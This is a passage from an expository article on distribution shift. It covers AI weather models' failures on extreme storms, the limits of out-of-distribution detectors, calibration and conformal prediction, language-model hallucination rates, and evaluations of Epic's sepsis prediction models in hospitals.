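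The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecast began a day before a storm crossed 988 hPa, the models trained without strong storms predicted the first day of strengthening with some skill. The predicted strengthening then slowed sharply near 988 hPa, and the pressure barely went below 980 hPa. When the forecast began a day after the crossing, with the storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

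An ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the problem. The models trained without strong storms matched the others on global weather, tropical weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and even the paths of the Category 5 storms. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI forecast the extremes?* that cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, so errors there have little effect on averages. If errors at those points started at the global average and then doubled, the global average would rise by 0.5%. The individual forecasts didn't look wrong either, because they showed a plausible, moderate storm. Such an error is especially dangerous for anyone deciding whether to evacuate a coast.

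The experiment is strong evidence about FourCastNet, since the random-removal models rule out the smaller dataset as the cause. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to fail in the same way because they learn similarly, but the team did not test any. They chose FourCastNet partly because training it takes relatively little compute, but each of the 25 models still took about a week on four graphics processors.

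### Strong storms in other places

The models trained without strong storms from one ocean basin did much better on Category 5 storms there than the models trained without any strong tropical storms. They predicted that every storm would strengthen, and for many storms the predicted pressure fell well below 970 hPa. On 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the models trained without strong storms from that basin performed about as well as the models trained on the full dataset.

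The models evidently learned something general about how cyclones strengthen, which they could apply in both oceans because cyclones work the same way in each. They could instead have learned that very low pressures occur in the Atlantic and never in the Pacific, since the inputs reveal where on the globe each point lies. The transfer was incomplete, possibly because these models had fewer strong storms to learn from. Of the samples removed to create the training set without any strong storms, about 51% contained a strong Western Pacific storm, and only about 9% contained one in the North Atlantic.

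Storms outside the tropics did not help, although all the training sets contained many of them and their pressures often fall below 988 hPa. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, while a storm at higher latitudes gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air. A tropical cyclone's fastest winds blow close to its centre, whereas very low pressure at higher latitudes often comes with light winds. The same pressure therefore occurs with different patterns of wind, temperature and moisture in the two kinds of storm. A developer who checked only whether each variable stayed within its global training range would have wrongly concluded that the training data had prepared the models for the pressure of a Category 5 storm.

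A common proposal is to make AI models obey physical laws, in the hope that they will then extrapolate better. Sun and colleagues checked one such law, which holds approximately in cyclones above the lowest layer of air:

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here V is the wind speed around the centre at distance r, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, g is gravity and f represents the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward force from the pressure difference, and the right side is the outward force on the circling air. ERA5 satisfies the equation. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from the full models violated it about as badly as forecasts from the models trained without strong storms. The full models predicted strong storms fairly well without satisfying the equation, so enforcing it might not make up for missing examples. Giving rare storms more weight in training would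 not help if the training data contains none. Sun and colleagues consider it more promising to add strong storms simulated with physics-based models.

### Forecasts of broken records

Deleting events from the training data requires retraining the model, which is expensive for the newest models. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) instead tested existing models on weather more extreme than the local training record. For each point on land and each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed from 1979 to 2017. They collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can account for thousands of these because it covers many grid points.

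Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all weather, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast length, and its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days. The AI models predicted temperatures that were too low for hot records and too high for cold records, and they predicted too few records overall. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken, whereas HRES's error on cold records hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a soft cap on the predictions near the most extreme local value in the training data.

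Weather that breaks a local record may still resemble events elsewhere in a model's global training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that GraphCast and another AI model, AIFS, forecast Dubai's extreme rainfall of 2024 up to eight days ahead. The rainfall was about twice the regional maximum in the training data, but similar events had occurred in other regions. This resembles the transfer between ocean basins. The version of GraphCast that Zhang and colleagues tested on 2020 data was also trained on data from 2018 and 2019, so some of the values they counted as records may have been in its training data.

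The growth of the errors is also weaker evidence of a cap than it looks. Each of the three AI models issues a single forecast. GraphCast was trained on squared error, which teaches a model to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather and Fuxi were trained on absolute error, which teaches a model to predict the median. Suppose the temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. The average and the median are both 38°C, so that is the best forecast by either measure. If the temperature reaches 41°C, the forecast is 3°C too low, and if it reaches 43°C, 5°C too low. The error grows with the margin above the record even though no forecaster could have done better with the same information. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Beyond the record*, as do Wessel, Spuler and colleagues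 (2026) in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*.

However, this does not explain why HRES did better. A single simulation picked at random from the same range of outcomes would also be 3°C too low on average when the temperature reached 41°C, and its root mean square error would be larger, at 3.6°C. Part of HRES's advantage on temperature may come from the choice of reference data. Zhang and colleagues scored the main AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own operational estimate of the weather, which is standard practice. They also compared versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with HRES using only the operational estimate, and HRES again did better. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues scored all the models against ERA5, on a coarser grid, the three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records two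 days ahead. HRES predicted the strength of record winds more accurately than the AI models under both references.

### Forecasts that give a range of outcomes

Leonardo Olivetti, who studies AI forecasts at Uppsala University, said that the three AI models belonged to an older generation (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). Newer probabilistic models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes, so they can assign some probability to a record even when their average forecast is below it.

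Wessel and colleagues compared two AI models, GenCast and FGN (also called WeatherNext 2), with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for FGN and 11–21% for GenCast. The physics-based ensemble's average forecast was off by 2.8 to 4.1°C on these records, compared with 1.4 to 2.9°C for the AI models. After a simple statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble matched the AI models on both measures, but not on scores that also count false alarms. The gap was smaller at weather stations, where 62–63% of records were hotter than every physics-based forecast and 50–52% were hotter than every AI forecast.

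Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles and found that they generally beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records, with mixed results for wind. But in forecasts two days ahead, about 99% of the improvement on heat records by one model, FGN, came from cases in which no record occurred, because it assigned lower probabilities to false alarms. A better score on records therefore doesn't necessarily mean better forecasts when a record is broken. The other three models improved both when records occurred and when they didn't. At the most extreme level the researchers examined, there were only 28 heat cases, too few to determine whether the models can predict heat far beyond the local record.

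Chalumeau and colleagues turned each ensemble's predicted cyclone positions into a probability map and measured the probability density at the storm's actual position. The density was higher for FGN than for the physics-based ensemble in about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, and higher for GenCast in 78%. But both AI models underestimated peak winds in the earlier part of the 15-day forecasts, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference.

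These results are compatible with the deletion experiment. FGN and GenCast were trained on an archive that included strong cyclones, so the 2025 storms were new examples of a kind already in their training data. A cyclone's position is also easier to predict than its strength, because the large-scale winds that steer it are not rare. FourCastNet predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about equally well with and without strong storms in its training data. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds, and FGN and GenCast may have reproduced this bias, so their weak winds do not show that they cannot extrapolate. To find out whether a probabilistic model handles missing storms better, someone would have to remove strong storms from its training data and retrain it.

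### A rainfall generator without Hurricane Harvey

Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) ran a deletion experiment on a probabilistic model, though not a forecasting model, in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*. Their model, StormGen, takes the first hours of a storm over southeast Texas and generates possible continuations, which engineers could use to test flood defences. The researchers withheld from training the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. They then used StormGen to generate 32 continuations from the beginning of each withheld storm. For a typical storm, 34.4% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the actual duration and the actual peak, and this share did not fall steadily as the storms became more severe.

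For Harvey, StormGen received a single hour of rainfall and generated 64 continuations. Their median rainfall over the next 24 hours in two Houston watersheds was 268 mm, and one in ten exceeded about 460 mm. The total in the reference data was 168 mm, so StormGen's rainfall was of the right order of magnitude but tended to be too high. FourCastNet had instead predicted storms that were too weak.

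Tsao and colleagues told StormGen to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict one from the state of the atmosphere. StormGen's results suggest that a model can combine features of lesser storms into something close to a storm missing from its training data. They do not show that it would have warned Houston, because it had been told to produce an extreme storm. A test of that would start StormGen from the first hour of many storms, both ordinary and extreme, without indicating which were extreme, and count the missed floods and false alarms.

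## Tests of whether a model's confidence reveals a shift

A shift does less harm if someone notices it in time. Most classifiers output a probability for each possible label, and the highest is the model's confidence in its prediction. If confidence fell whenever a case was unfamiliar, a hospital could rely on the model for familiar cases and send the rest to a doctor.

### The reject option

Under the reject option, a model predicts only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Take a blood test whose results average −1 in healthy patients and +1 in sick ones. Both groups are equally common, and their results follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The probability that a patient with result x is sick is then

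P(sick | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x))

which is the kind of formula that logistic regression fits. The decision boundary is at 0. A model that always answers is wrong about 15.9% of patients. With a confidence threshold of 90%, it abstains on results between −1.1 and 1.1, which is about 52% of patients, and is wrong about only 3.7% of the rest.

This works because the two groups overlap near 0, and many training patients have results there. But a training set of 1,000 patients would on average contain fewer than one result above 4. At x = 10 the model's confidence is 99.9999998%, so it answers with no training data nearby, even though it abstains near 0, where data are plentiful. A result of 10 might come from a broken instrument or a disease absent from the training data. Even if neither is true, the answer depends heavily on the assumed distributions. If healthy patients' results had a standard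 deviation of 1.3 instead of 1, a patient with a result of 10 would have about a 99% probability of being healthy. Varshney and Alemzadeh identified this flaw in abstaining only near the boundary.

### Neural networks far from their training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that if almost any input to a ReLU network is multiplied by a growing number, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100%. The scaled input eventually enters, and never leaves, a region where each class's score changes linearly, so the gap between the top two scores keeps growing. With two classes, a gap of 10 already gives a confidence of 99.995%. The proof requires that no two classes have identical slopes in any linear region, which is practically always true of a normally trained network.

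Neither a reject option nor dividing all the scores by a constant solves this, because the gap still grows without limit. The theorem does not directly cover images, because their pixel values have a fixed range, but networks can also give confident answers on images of pure noise. Hein and colleagues reduced the problem by adding noise images to the training data and teaching the network to give every class the same probability on them. For each noise image, they searched for the nearby image on which the network was most confident and trained on that one. Confidence also fell on unrelated collections of real images, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

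Other designs avoid this problem. A radial basis function network adds up bumps centred on the training points, each of height exp(−γ · distance²) times a weight. Far from the data, the bumps shrink towards zero, so the predicted class probabilities become nearly equal. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a ReLU network and proves that its probability dominates far from the training data. Both designs protect against overconfidence on distant inputs, but an image of an unfamiliar object can be close to the training data.

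### What the main estimators measure

One alternative to a single network's confidence is disagreement within an ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The total uncertainty splits into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

Entropy is 1 bit for a 50/50 prediction and 0 for a prediction of 0% or 100%. If two networks both give a patient a 50% chance of being sick, the disagreement is 0 and the case itself is ambiguous. If one gives 100% and the other 0%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement is 1 bit, because the training data don't determine the answer.

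Disagreement may not reveal mistakes that all the networks share. Suppose five logistic regressions for the blood test have slopes between 1.8 and 2.2 instead of exactly 2. At x = 0.5 their probabilities range from 71% to 75%. At x = 10, where they have no training data, their probabilities all exceed 99.99999%, so they agree more closely there than at x = 0.5.

Bayesian methods average over all possible parameter values, weighted by how well each fits the data and the developer's prior expectations. This takes too much computation for a large network, so developers approximate it, for example by treating only the last layer's parameters as uncertain. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested such an approximation on a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. It became worse at detecting other objects as the training set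 grew. They argue that epistemic uncertainty (here, uncertainty about the parameters) is the wrong quantity to measure, because it would vanish with unlimited training data even though other objects would still exist.

That argument is convincing for models with few uncertain parameters, where data from one region reduce uncertainty everywhere. It is weaker for the Gaussian process described earlier, in which a million measurements at one point can leave the uncertainty at a distant point almost unchanged.

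A third approach measures how far an input is from the training data, usually by comparing the features that the network computes rather than raw pixels. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, scales the distance to each class's centre by how much the features normally vary. In the blood test example, a result of 10 is nine standard deviations from the centre of the nearer class, so this method would easily flag it. The method fails when the network has not learned the relevant features. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and the features it computed for the two overlapped almost entirely.

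Researchers usually score such detectors by the AUROC, the probability that the detector assigns a higher anomaly score to a randomly chosen unfamiliar case than to a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537 on the dogs.

Density models, the fourth type, learn only from inputs and estimate how probable each input is under the training distribution. A low density seems a natural warning sign, but it can miss a shift. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) reported that models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to their own training images.

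For a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose an image has 1,000 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training data. Foreign images have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The training density is highest where all the features are 0, and the foreign images lie closer to that point. A typical foreign image therefore has a density about 10¹⁶³ times that of a typical training image. The training distribution would still almost never produce such an image, because the region where the foreign images lie is so small that its total probability is tiny despite the high density.

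Better density models do not necessarily solve this. When Li and colleagues made a density model of network features fit its training data progressively worse, it got steadily better at detecting images from a different distribution. They point out that detection depends on how probable an input is under both the training distribution and the other distribution, and a density model estimates only the first.

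### Calibration as the shift grows

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared several methods of estimating confidence on increasingly corrupted images, and on text and advertising data. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift grew, and good calibration on ordinary test data did not ensure it on shifted data. Rescaling a network's confidence using held-back data, a standard correction, worked well without a shift but much less well with one. Ensembles did best overall, and as few as five networks gave most of the benefit.

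The networks in that study are old, but the general pattern has held. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) summarises the evidence similarly: ensembles often improve calibration under moderate shift, but inputs with a very different meaning can still produce confident failures.

### Testing a whole population

A thousand blood results of 1.5 in a row would reveal a shift, though a single one would not. Two-sample tests compare a batch of deployment cases with the training data and estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

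The screening test discussed earlier flagged 18% of patients in training and 10.8% after the disease became rarer. In a batch of 1,000 patients, that drop is about six times the standard error, so a statistical test would detect it almost every time. In a batch of 20, the expected number of alarms falls only from 3.6 to 2.2, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

Images have too many pixels to compare one by one, so *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) first reduced each image to a few numbers. The method that worked best overall used the outputs of a classifier trained on the original data. For each class, the paper compared the distributions of predicted probability in the two samples by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Testing ten classes gives ten chances of a false alarm, so each test used a stricter threshold of 0.5% to keep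 the overall rate at 5%.

A detected shift may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found one in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set slant slightly differently from those in the test set. The difference was statistically clear but did not matter for recognising the digits. With enough data, a test will detect almost any difference, however small. A hospital that ran a test every day with a 5% false alarm rate would also get about 18 false alarms a year, and its staff might start to ignore the alarms.

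A harmful shift may also go undetected. No test on inputs can find a pure concept shift like the job seeker's change of mind. Tests can also miss a shift in rare cases. If a condition that the model always misses goes from affecting 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 1,000, the expected number of cases in a batch of 1,000 patients rises from 0.1 to 1, which no test could reliably distinguish from chance. Tests on outputs can miss a shift if the wrong outputs look normal, as they did when FourCastNet forecast moderate storms in place of the strongest ones.

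Judging whether a shift is harmful requires labels. Rabanser and colleagues suggest first labeling the cases that a classifier most confidently assigns to the deployment sample. This saves effort, but the errors on those cases may be worse than the average error in deployment.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A common version has three steps:

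1. Hold back n labelled cases and give each a score, for example 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
2. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1) × 90%, rounded up, as the cut-off.
3. For a new case, include every label whose score would be no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 held-back cases, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score. If the new case comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the cut-off. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or uncalibrated, although a poor model produces larger sets.

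The guarantee is an average over cases. In a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B, prediction sets that contain the right answer for 95% of A and only 45% of B meet the 90% guarantee overall. If the mix changes to 40% A and 60% B, the figure drops to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 45% = 65%, and the procedure would not reveal the drop. In general, the probability that a set contains the right answer can fall by up to the total variation distance between the two distributions. Here that distance is 50 percentage points, so the general guarantee is only 40%.

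*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to restore the guarantee by weighting the held-back cases by the density ratio. This method has the same weaknesses as importance weighting. Large sets are not a dependable warning either. In the blood test example, the set for a result of 10 would contain only "sick", because the procedure relies on the same overconfident probabilities.

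### Whether detectors answer the right question

Li and colleagues mainly argue that popular detectors do not test whether a case comes from a different distribution. Confidence-based methods measure how uncertain the model is about the label, and feature-based methods measure how unusual the network's internal signals are. Confidence can be low for a familiar photograph that contains both a desk and a chair, and high for an unfamiliar object.

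Their experiments support this. They tested 14 ImageNet models with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. At those thresholds, methods based on confidence also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. Detection improved only slowly as models got larger. Even for the largest, which had learned from internet-scale data, a classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images had an AUROC below 0.95, because some of those features were indistinguishable.

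*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that detectors should look for wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar inputs, because users need to know whether a prediction is wrong. Suppose a model makes 45 errors on 900 familiar cases and 30 errors on 100 unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar cases would reject all 100, including 70 correct predictions, and catch only 30 of the 75 errors. In the paper's experiments, detectors with very good scores for spotting unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety, and the scores did not identify the detector that caught errors best.

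The two criticisms can lead to opposite verdicts on the same result. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another almost never flagged examples from a second dataset, SNLI. They count this as a failure. But SNLI has the same task and three labels, so the model may have answered many of its examples correctly, and rejecting them would have meant discarding those correct answers.

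One response is to test for unfamiliar inputs and prediction errors together. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) treats the two tasks as complementary and proposes measures that score a classifier on both. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitors to camera-based aircraft landing, draws on Guérin and colleagues' idea of a model's scope, the set of inputs on which it is acceptably accurate.

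Another response is that some benchmarks make detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one widely used test had placed a class from the training data among the supposedly unfamiliar cases. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, worse than chance, as would be expected if it correctly treated that class as familiar. Fixing the mistake raised the score to 0.911. The paper presents this finding as a complement to Li and colleagues' argument, not a rebuttal, and such a mistake cannot explain the failures on clean data.

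Detection also remains poor in some practical fields. *MOOD* (November 2026), a benchmark on predicting the properties of materials, found most detectors close to chance. Distance-based methods did best, but their average AUROC was only 0.553, even when the researchers picked the best of them for each setting in hindsight. The detectors closed at most 37% of the gap between abstaining at random and abstaining on exactly the right cases.

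Li and colleagues want methods for estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. A developer with a batch of deployment inputs can already do this by training a classifier to distinguish them from the training data. The abstention guarantees of Goldwasser and colleagues also rely on such a batch. Estimating the probability is hardest for the first unfamiliar input, before the developer has a batch.

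### What a threshold can guarantee

In August 2026, Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *HalluPrism*, stated the limit of all these scores formally. Let R be any score, τ a threshold chosen on validation data, and "unsafe" mean that the model should not have answered. The error rate measured in validation carries over to deployment only under an assumption such as

P_deployment(unsafe | R ≥ τ) = P_validation(unsafe | R ≥ τ)

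Without an assumption of this kind, the error rate among accepted cases can reach 100%. The proof uses a deployment distribution containing only unsafe cases with scores above τ. In the blood test example, these would be healthy patients with results above 1.1. The model would answer all of them and always be wrong, although its error rate in validation was 3.7%.

This simple result resembles the earlier point that a set of all possible distributions always includes a disastrous one. It is useful because it is general, covering ensemble disagreement, distances and conformal scores alike. An upper limit on the deployment error would be enough for a hospital, which does not need exact equality. Prakash and colleagues do not reject thresholds, and confidence was a useful guide in their experiments. For four families of models that answer questions about images, it ranked correct answers above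 wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84. Three formulas that combined it with other warning signs did worse.

They also replaced each image with a blank one. The models' average confidence stayed at or above 91% of its original level in every combination of model and dataset. Some of this confidence was justified, since "no" is the right answer to whether a blank image contains a dog. But the result shows that a model can lose all the visual evidence for its answer and remain almost as confident.

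### How often language models guess

Users of language models seldom see probabilities, so what matters to them is whether the model admits that it does not know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of difficult factual questions, which *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The rate leaves out correct answers, so it measures how often a model guesses wrongly on questions it fails to answer correctly, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. The table gives results from autumn 2026.

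| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

The first two figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The firm reported the third in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and the fourth in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

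A model can have a low hallucination rate without answering more questions correctly, since one that always abstained would score 0%. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and ignores abstentions. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Opus answers about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. Opus gives more correct answers, but about one in five of its answers is wrong, compared with one in fourteen for Carbon. Which model is safer depends on whether the user can check the answers.

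A model can guess less often without losing knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's hallucination rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. Those figures predate an October revision that removed questions that had become too easy, so they are not strictly comparable with the table. The questions also test gaps in factual knowledge, and a model that abstains on an obscure date may still answer confidently when a patient's symptoms do not fit any pattern in its training data.

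## Observations of medical AI in hospitals and clinics

In the weather experiments, researchers chose which storms to delete, so they knew what had caused the errors. They have no such control in hospitals, because many things change at once when a model moves to a new one. The researchers who test the model there may also define the disease differently from its developers, so a fall in accuracy can have several causes, only some of which are distribution shifts.

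The standard test is external validation, in which researchers apply a finished model to patients from another hospital, another country or a later period. Internal validation uses patients from the original dataset, so it cannot reveal a shift. Most studies of both kinds report the AUROC, the probability that a random patient with the condition gets a higher risk score than a random patient without it. A pure label shift leaves the AUROC unchanged but can make most alarms false, so a good study also reports what share of alarms are correct and whether the predicted risks match the observed ones.

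### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment improves survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it without an adequate independent evaluation.

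Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but they measured 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), of which 843 (about 12%) were sepsis cases. It missed the other 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

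Doctors had already recognised many of the cases that the model caught. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whom they might otherwise have treated late. Epic cited these 183 patients as evidence of the model's value, in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company also objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms and more missed cases, but it would not have changed the AUROC.

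Much of the drop to 0.63 probably came from how sepsis was labeled rather than from a distribution shift. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such labels by detecting that doctors have started to act. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

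A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital found that the model's accuracy depended on when its predictions were made. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.87 over the whole hospital stay, 0.62 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A move between hospitals cannot explain these differences, because all three figures come from one hospital. But a model that relies on doctors' orders may become less accurate when doctors change their habits, which is a form of distribution shift.

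The Epic sepsis model's accuracy varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. One possible reason is that very sick patients without sepsis have symptoms that resemble those of sepsis. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that the model detected only 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments in Texas, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

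### A sepsis alert in the pandemic

The University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the decision to false alarms caused by a change in the patients. COVID-19 is a viral disease that causes fever, so a fever became weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis. The probability of sepsis given the same readings, P(Y|X), had therefore changed.

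Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the number of sepsis alerts in the week three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the number in the week three weeks after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

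Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the share of patients triggering alerts would have risen only to 953/6,634, or 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from new patients or from existing patients who became more likely to trigger alerts. Many of these patients may have been in danger, since more than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died.

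The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show how many of the extra alerts were false. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious but do not give a count. The evidence that the model became less accurate therefore comes mainly from the judgement of the hospital's staff. There is stronger evidence that it became a burden, since nurses had complained that the number of alerts was untenable, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Staff would have found it harder to notice a shift that made the model miss more cases, because an alert that never appears does not interrupt anyone's work.

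### The second Epic model

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits and stays in four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it. Because a hospital can choose its own score threshold, they compared the health systems at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

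| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

These AUROCs are close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and the new version did better than the old one in all four systems. The model therefore still performed well in new places, at least after local adjustment. However, thresholds did not transfer. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37.

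Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores in the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis during that time. If those cases count as missed, as in the last row of the table, the share caught falls from 60% to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. The difference reflects how quickly each hospital runs blood tests as well as how well the model works.

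The definition of sepsis can affect the model's measured performance about as much as the choice of hospital. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied a locally trained copy of the new version to 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area. Its AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions they used, a range nearly as wide as the one across the four health systems.

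The mix of patients also affects the AUROC. In the same study, about two thirds of the visits were to an emergency department and ended without admission. Sepsis was rare in this group and comparatively easy to rule out. The AUROC was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, compared with 0.89 overall under the same definition. Two hospitals could report very different figures for an equally good model if one counted emergency visits and the other only admissions.

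A third evaluation shows that a model's measured performance depends heavily on what researchers count as a prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local adjustment on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals in the Boston area. They first used one score per hospitalisation, as many studies do. They took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for the others. The AUROC was 0.86, as high as in some of the health systems that had adjusted the model.

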